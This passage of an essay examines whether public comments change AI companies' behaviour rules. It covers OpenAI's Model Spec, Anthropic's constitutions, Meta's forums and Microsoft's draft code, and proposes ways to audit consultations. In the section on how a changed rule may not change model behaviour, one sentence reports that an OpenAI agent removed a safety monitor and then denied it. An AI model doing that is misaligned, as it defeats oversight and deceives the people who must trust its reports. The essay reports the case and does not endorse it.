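OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and used the ranker to test whether that wording brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In one version the model read conversations in large batches, and in another it read them one at a time. The two versions' proposals overlapped a good deal.

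In the second method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted the changes. A model then checked whether people's written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. This method found things the automated one missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice an indirect sign that someone was suicidal. But a researcher can read only so many explanations, so this method would struggle with a much larger panel.

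OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which asked for what the Spec already meant to require, and changes of principle, which asked for something different. Federal agencies find clarifications much easier to accept, and OpenAI's process had a similar bias. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels, especially the top level, which it reserves for itself.

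Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing what participants wanted against safety policy, practical difficulties and changes the company was already making. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI's longest discussion of obstacles is about political content and erotica. Someone who is happy for a chatbot to write one political message may not have considered a campaign using it to produce a million, and someone who approves of erotica for adults may not have considered how to keep it from children.

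Both concerns are reasonable, but they partly result from how OpenAI designed the study. It asked people about individual answers without telling them about these risks, then discounted their preferences because they had not considered the risks. A deliberative forum could have presented the same trade-offs to participants and let them decide. OpenAI accepts that it needs methods that give people more context and time.

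OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals. Someone might prefer a blunt answer to a question about astrology, for example, without wanting a general rule that models should be blunt about it. OpenAI wrote that the only way to be sure participants supported the proposals would be to go back and ask them. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared, so the study did little to settle questions that divide the public.

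Even with these weaknesses, the study is much better evidence of influence than OpenAI's general thanks for feedback. The proposals started from participants' answers, and the company described what it did with them and released the data. But the internal review also considered changes already on the way, so OpenAI might have made some of the adopted changes anyway.

### What OpenAI credited in 2026

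OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives the fullest description of who decides what goes into the document. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and a broad group from different parts of the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording.

OpenAI wrote that it had made "many changes" since 2024 because of public feedback, which came through forms, published critiques and its studies of public opinion. It listed public feedback as one of four things that usually lead to an update, along with problems that staff notice during testing, changes in its safety policies, and new products or abilities. It did not say how much each contributes.

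The post also suggests why an outsider may find it hard to change anything fundamental. OpenAI aims to describe how its models should behave zero to three months ahead, so most of what it publishes is already happening or firmly planned. The post adds that much of the writing is "translation" of existing work on behaviour and safety into simpler language. Someone who objects to a rule in the Spec may therefore be objecting to a decision another team made months earlier, as often happens with a federal rule.

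Later updates credited the public less. The entry for 18 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers, clearer guidance on questions with false premises, and a new section on being clear about what a model can do. It does not mention public input. Release notes are short, so there may still have been some, but the entry gives no way to trace these changes to it.

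The largest reorganisation of the Spec came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI arranged it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This reasoning came from within the company and has no obvious link to public comments.

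OpenAI did ask for comments on the new Model Spec, but as in 2024, it asked when it published the finished text. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants people to say where they disagree with the balance the text strikes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI will keep revising the Spec as it learns from research, real use and feedback.

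A comment that changes the Spec also may not change how OpenAI's models behave. Drone owners no longer had to meet the FAA's internet requirement once the agency deleted it, but OpenAI has to train its models to follow a changed rule, and the training may not work. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that the week before the October update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Outsiders can check some of this using a set of test prompts that OpenAI has published.

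### One critic's requests

OpenAI doesn't publish the comments it receives, so the best way to follow one is to start with somebody who commented in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a long critique soon after the first version of the Spec came out in 2024. The critique went through the rules one by one and included a rewritten version. The table compares some of his requests with what OpenAI has since published.

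| Request in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A firm rule against lying | A section called "Do not lie", but users can override it with an explicit instruction |
| A default against adapting to a user's views unless the user asks for that | Guidance against flattery. The model should take a particular side only if someone explicitly asks |
| A clearer line between fixed rules and defaults | Every policy now has a level of authority, which determines who can override it |
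| Benefit to humanity should limit what the model does for users, and should not give it a duty of its own | Models should avoid causing serious harm. OpenAI calls benefiting humanity its own goal, not one for models to pursue by themselves |
| Erotica and gore for users who ask | In August 2025, the Spec and OpenAI's panel still differed on sexual and graphic content |
| A ban on a few harmless words, such as "bamboozle", so that anyone who gets a model to say one has shown that its safeguards failed | OpenAI's accounts of its updates do not mention one |

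OpenAI's changes match the first four requests fairly well, although its rule against lying is weaker than the one Mowshowitz wanted. But many other people would have made the same requests, since few critics of chatbots want them to lie or flatter. OpenAI also had its own reason to act on flattery: in April 2025 it had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering. The company could have made all four changes without reading the critique.

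The sixth request would have been much better evidence if OpenAI had adopted it. Hardly anyone else would have suggested banning "bamboozle", so if the word had appeared in the next version, the idea would almost certainly have come from Mowshowitz. Unusual requests are the easiest to trace, but a company is probably less likely to adopt them than requests that dozens of people have made and its own staff already favour. Outsiders who rely on such matches will therefore find mostly weak evidence, even if the company reads every comment carefully.

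Mowshowitz is also better placed than most commenters to influence OpenAI. His newsletter has many readers in the AI industry, and OpenAI lists published critiques among its sources of feedback. The same requests submitted through the online form might have had less effect, but people outside the company couldn't tell whether they did.

Mowshowitz was less happy with parts of the October 2026 text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the overall approach much the same as before and the company's red lines unchanged. But OpenAI had removed the sections that told models to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz would have given them more authority instead. OpenAI had also lowered the authority of its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, so that users can now override it. Mowshowitz disliked that change too, but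 welcomed some new material, including a section on supporting human oversight. The new version was already in force, so these comments could affect only a later one.

### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

An Anthropic experiment comes unusually close to showing how public input affects a model. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 short statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them through Polis, an online discussion tool.

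The researchers dropped statements that most people rejected and ones that divided the main opinion groups, such as a proposal that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. They merged duplicates and turned the rest into a list of principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on making the chatbot accessible, for example to disabled people.

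Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a similar model on the company's own. Comparing the two showed roughly what difference the public's input made. Researchers who study federal rules can't make this comparison, because they never see the rule an agency would have issued without comments. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, including age, disability and race.

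This shows that a panel's rules can change how a model behaves without making it less useful. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's products, because neither model was released to customers. The experiment had a smaller effect on those products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights, as a result of the experiment. This is probably the clearest case of public input changing an AI company's rules, because the company identified both the change and its source. However, it was only one principle, on a subject where Anthropic had little reason to disagree.

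Participants had more freedom on Polis than on OpenAI's panel because they could write statements as well as judge answers. But they did not debate each other or hear from experts, so the exercise was still closer to a panel than to a deliberative forum.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasoning to Claude. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and expected to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. This was expert consultation rather than any of the three methods above, and Anthropic published the constitution as a finished text.

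The experts may well have improved the constitution, and a philosopher is more likely than a random member of the public to find a flaw in a long argument about ethics. But experts chosen by the company cannot tell it much about what Claude's users want. The new form also makes public influence harder to trace. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. It is much harder to tell whose comment changed a description of good character than to see whether a company has added a rule about disability to a list.

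### Meta's forums

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. A later forum, on AI agents that carry out tasks for people, included participants from India and Nigeria.

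In the first forum, majorities in every country thought chatbots should be able to use people's past conversations to give better answers, as long as users knew about it. They also accepted human-like chatbots on the same condition. Meta has since given its own chatbot a memory. This matches the participants' views, but competitors' chatbots gained memories at around the same time, and Meta had a commercial reason to add one. The forum may have reassured the company without changing its plans.

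We can't say much more than this because Meta kept its detailed rules for chatbots private. In August 2025 Reuters obtained a copy and reported that the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and the change came within weeks of Reuters getting the text. Careful discussion among 1,500 people had not exposed the rule, probably because nobody had shown it to them.

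### Microsoft's draft

Microsoft is following something closer to the American procedure. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models, and its announcement, *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), calls this a public consultation. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), the company is not yet using the principles to train its models. It plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use that to guide its models from 2027.

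This order lets Microsoft change the text without having to retrain a model that already follows it. Neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's 2026 constitution gave outsiders a comparable chance to influence the text. Readers will also be able to compare the revised code with the published draft.

Microsoft's draft is already 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and its main purpose looks settled. Woollacott describes a single overriding objective, that humans must keep meaningful control over AI. The draft bars models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive hacking and trying to evade human oversight. Commenters are unlikely to change these rules, and few would want to. They have a better chance on questions such as when a model should refuse a merely distasteful request,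 or how much it should tell users about its reasons. The draft also bans violent and sexually explicit content. OpenAI's panel disagreed with the Model Spec on this subject, so Microsoft may hear a similar objection.

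## What would make an open call on AI behaviour rules count?

When an AI company invites comments on its behaviour rules, outsiders can't see whether it intends to use them, but they can see how it runs the call. Research on agencies and platforms suggests seven things to check. A company could pass all seven checks and still reject every comment for good reasons. If it fails most of them, the comments probably won't change much, and outsiders couldn't tell if they did.

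| Test | Finding behind it | How strong | Does it carry over to companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish a specific text? | UK ministers backed away from their copyright plan after naming an option that opponents could attack | Weak: one case, with a lot of other pressure | Yes |
| Could it still change the text? | Of 19 US transport rules, six failed before the draft and one after | Moderate: a small sample, but officials describe the same thing | Yes |
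| Did it ask precise questions? | Agencies respond more to longer, more detailed comments | Indirect: these studies did not test whether questions produce them | Yes |
| Did it publish the comments? | Researchers can trace a comment into a US rule because dockets are public | Strong for checking influence, but no evidence that publishing increases it | Yes, if it protects people's privacy |
| Did it give reasons for refusals? | With no duty to answer, US agencies left 26 of 77 comment files unanswered | Moderate | Only as a promise |
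| Did it link changes to comments? | When agencies said they agreed with a comment, its wording entered the rule 74% of the time, against under 3% when they disagreed | Strong as a guide to the text, weak on cause | Yes |
| Can an outsider compel an answer? | US courts can block a rule over an unanswered comment | Strong for longer replies, weak for changed policies | No, unless the company or a law gives someone that power |

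A text is specific enough if people can tell what would break it. OpenAI asks its writers for rules that let someone answer a realistic prompt in a way another reader would clearly recognise as following or breaking them. "The model should not tell white lies to spare a user's feelings" meets that standard, but "the model should be kind" is too vague. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that training a model on written principles makes public debate easier than training it on the choices of paid raters. Vague principles would lose much of that advantage.

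If a company starts training on its rules before it calls for comments, the comments can affect only the next version. Readers can compare the two dates to judge whether the company could still change the text. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies agency procedure, advises agencies to consider asking for comments before they have a draft. ACUS's *Early Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (2021) also suggests that the draft should discuss reasonable options the agency rejected, and why. An AI company could do the same for its hardest cases, and would have more freedom than an agency to switch options because the logical-outgrowth rule does not apply to it.

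ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommends that agencies with specific questions put them in the notice. An AI company that asks "What do you think of our approach to teenagers?" will mostly get opinions, while "If the model suspects that a user is under 18, should it say so or just change its answers?" might get a useful reply from a teacher. The company also needs to leave room for comments on things it didn't ask about, or it will hear only about problems it already knows about.

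Explaining a refusal matters even when the refusal stands. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on research showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they get an explanation they can follow. Abiri wants public rulebooks, stable logs of changes, statements of reasons, and an impartial body that can review decisions again by a published deadline. A company can do all of this by itself except the impartial review, which would require it to give up some control, as Meta did when it promised to answer its Oversight Board within 60 days.

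### Auditing 4,000 submissions

Suppose a company publishes draft behaviour rules and receives 4,000 submissions, of which 2,600 are copies of five campaign letters. Counting each letter once leaves 1,405 distinct submissions. About 900 of them praise or condemn the company in general terms, and the other 500 or so ask for particular changes. After merging the repeats, staff have 240 distinct requests.

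The final rules match 60 of those requests, but the company had already planned 36 of these changes before the call opened. It had not planned the other 24. One of the planned changes was that the model should explain its refusals, which a campaign had requested in 1,500 copies of a letter. Another 300 people asked for at least one of the other 59 changes. The company could report any of these figures.

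| Count | Out of | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 submissions that asked for something now in the rules | 4,000 submissions | 45% |
| 60 requests now in the rules | 240 distinct requests | 25% |
| 24 adopted requests that were not already planned | 204 requests that were not already planned | 12% |
| 24 adopted requests that were not already planned | 1,405 distinct submissions | 1.7% |
| 24 adopted requests that were not already planned | 4,000 submissions | 0.6% |

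The 12% figure is the most informative because it is a share of requests and leaves out those the company was going to grant anyway. The 45% mostly reflects one campaign that asked for a change already planned. A critic who quoted the 0.6% would mislead readers as much as someone who quoted the 45%, because nobody should expect 4,000 letters to contain 4,000 different ideas.

Even the 12% figure gives every request equal weight. If 17 of the 24 only clarified the wording and 7 changed what the model does, then 7 of 204 requests, or 3.4%, changed its behaviour.

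Counting requests also stops machine-written letters from distorting the result, since 2,600 differently worded letters asking for the same thing add only one request to the list.

Real totals can be at least as confusing. When Marcum and Haddad checked the docket for a recent EPA rule on protected waters, it listed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, probably because the EPA posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. If the EPA adopted 50 requests, that would be 0.04% of the comments received or 2.4% of those posted. ACUS recommends that agencies include duplicates in the reported total and, if they can, also report the number of duplicates separately. It takes no position on how much weight to give the numbers.

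### Writing down the answer first

These results depend heavily on how many changes the company had already planned, which normally only the company knows. Before opening the call, the company could solve this by recording the text it would adopt if nobody commented.

The published draft is no substitute for the recorded text, because a company, like an agency, can propose a stricter rule than it expects to adopt. If the draft bans all graphic violence but staff already expect to allow it in fiction for adults, the recorded text would show that novelists' objections did not change the outcome.

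The company could keep its intentions private until the call ends by leaving the file that records them with an outside auditor. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that a program calculates from it. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different string. When the company releases the file after the call, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the company did not rewrite its intentions after reading the comments.

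The record should also list the rules that staff were unsure about, with a rough probability of keeping each one. If staff gave a rule a 30% chance and then kept it after many people explained why they relied on it, the comments may well have saved it.

A company that wanted to look responsive could cheat by recording a worse text than the one it meant to adopt. An auditor could check the record against the company's training instructions and internal tests from the same weeks, since those would be harder to fake. Plans also change for reasons unrelated to the comments, such as an embarrassing incident, so staff would need to log the reason for each change as they make it. If the company softened a rule beforehand because it expected complaints, the record would not show that influence.

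An AI company could go further and run an experiment that the APA rarely allows agencies to do. If 40 sections of its rules were undecided, it could pick 20 at random, invite comments on those, and later compare all 40 with the recorded text. If 9 of the 20 open sections changed and 5 of the other 20 did, the comments would seem to account for about four changes. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the company would have to repeat the exercise over several rounds. The comparison might also understate the effect, because people would write in about the closed sections too, and a good comment on honesty might change the section on flattery. ACUS encourages agencies to do something similar on a modest scale, by testing different ways of asking for early input and sharing data on how well they work.

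### An open call or a panel?

An open call is better than a random panel at finding problems the company has missed. Suppose one user in 5,000 is a nurse or pharmacist who asks a chatbot about lethal doses for legitimate reasons, and a draft rule would block them. A panel of 1,000 randomly chosen users has only about an 18% chance of including one of them, and the company may not ask the panel about drugs at all. An open call sent to 200,000 users would reach about 40 of them. If one in ten replies, the company gets four letters explaining the problem, and one good letter could be enough to alert it.

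A panel is better for measuring how common an opinion is. The 4,000 self-selected submissions can't show whether most users would accept erotica for adults. A random sample of 1,000 users would estimate the share who would to within about three percentage points, though paid panels are rarely random.

The company has more control over a panel than over an open call, because it sets the panel's questions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that consultation in city planning does not settle doubts about legitimacy if the authorities still control the agenda, the data and the criteria for judging the results. An open call reduces the company's control over the agenda, but not over the data or the criteria.

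The two methods work better in sequence. The company could run the open call first, pick out the requests that divide people, and give them to a panel along with the best arguments from each side. Commenters could choose some of the panel's questions. The panel should then see the proposed wording, a step OpenAI left out of its 2025 study.

Sometimes the panel will stay divided. For these cases, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Living constitutions*, written with a Danish national AI model in mind, that each rule be marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. The document would give the main version of a contested rule and at least one minority version, along with who proposed each and why. Readers would notice if one group's version were always the minority one. Too many contested rules would make the document hard to follow, so anyone who wants a rule marked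 as contested would have to show that the disagreement survived informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts.

An institution can ignore a panel's answers as easily as responses to an open call. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites proposals that a model's constitution needs deliberation by a representative public to be democratically legitimate. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026 does not mention the company's 2023 panel, so readers cannot tell what became of the panel's suggestions.

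### Speed, expertise and secrecy

AI companies can reasonably object that their models change faster than a comment cycle. OpenAI writes its Model Spec to cover the next three months at most. A draft of ACUS's *Statement of Principles for Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking* (2023) advises agencies to allow at least 30 days for comments, or 60 for significant rules. A 30-day call could fit into three months, but a 60-day call would leave hardly any time to read the replies and retrain a model.

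Yet much of the text changes slowly. OpenAI, for example, kept its red lines in its October 2026 rewrite. A company could consult on its lasting principles once a year and fix urgent problems immediately, taking comments on those fixes afterwards. US agencies have a similar problem with emergency rules. In December 2024, ACUS recommended ways to keep the public involved in them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toward a More Accessible and Accountable Administrative State*. Agencies have often failed to answer comments on rules already in force, so a company that takes comments afterwards should set a date for its reply.

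Reading the comments may take longer than collecting them. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which 1,000 citizens propose rules and dispute existing ones, while a committee can handle 20 items per round. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, because the citizens made 20 new proposals per round and disputes added to the queue. When some citizens disputed every rule they reviewed to clog the system, the average backlog was 2,737. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but a company that opens a call needs to budget for people to read the comments.

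Another objection is that behaviour rules need expert judgement. ACUS accepts that some subjects are too obscure for public input to help, and an outsider can't know that a sensible-sounding rule will make a model refuse harmless requests once the company trains on it. But Mendelson's point that agency staff have no special expertise in value judgments applies to engineers too, for example when they decide how many adults a chatbot may inconvenience to protect children. Experts the company would not have thought to recruit, such as pharmacists and teachers, can also answer an open call. The company could ask the public what the model should do, and have its own staff work out whether training can achieve it.

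Companies also can't publish everything. A precise account of which chemistry questions a model will answer would help someone trying to get weapons advice out of it. A company can still publish the rule and its purpose, hold back the thresholds, and let a few vetted outsiders read the full version. It should also publish how many passages it has withheld and the reason for each, because secrecy can hide rules that have nothing to do with security, such as Meta's private guidance allowing romantic conversations with children.

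Some models may also fall outside the published rules. Abiri notes that Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones, and that Anthropic told *Time* it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same text. An open call on the published text would not cover those models, though the stakes may be highest there.

### Unearned legitimacy

The hardest objection to answer is that a consultation with no power can make a company's rules look more legitimate than they are. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the term "participation-washing" for inviting people in without giving them real decision-making power or following through. In interviews for *Going public* (2023), two people working in commercial AI labs raised the term themselves, and some interviewees described a tension between participation and business needs.

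Many critics use Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, a scale published in 1969. At the bottom, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform and consult people but need not act on what they hear. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. Nearly every open call by an AI company belongs in the middle. So does an ordinary American comment period, although a court can at least require the agency to answer the comments.

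More careful procedure does not move a company up the ladder. *Power to the People* (2022) argues that participation run by private organisations "cannot stand in for democratic politics", and Abiri thinks that good corporate procedure can make decisions less arbitrary but does not explain why the company should make them. Both are right. If people think a legislature should decide how chatbots treat children, a well-run call from OpenAI does not answer their objection.

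A company could move up the ladder by sharing the decision. Beltoft and colleagues propose a joint committee of developers and citizens, and they simulated one with 50 seats. When at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, a committee with 75% developers kept out almost all harmful rules, while one with 25% developers let them in. But they assumed that developers never act in bad faith, which critics of these companies doubt. They also concede that participation-washing is hard to prevent through design.

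Cancelling the consultation would not make the company more accountable. The company would still write the rules, and outsiders would know less about the objections it had rejected. A published record of comments and refusals would also help a legislator who later wanted to regulate the subject.

The company can at least avoid overstating the public's role in its decisions. ACUS advises agencies to explain how they will use public input. An AI company might promise in its notice to read every comment and answer each distinct request by a certain date, and state that the company will make the final decision. People who object to that arrangement would then know to write to their legislators as well.
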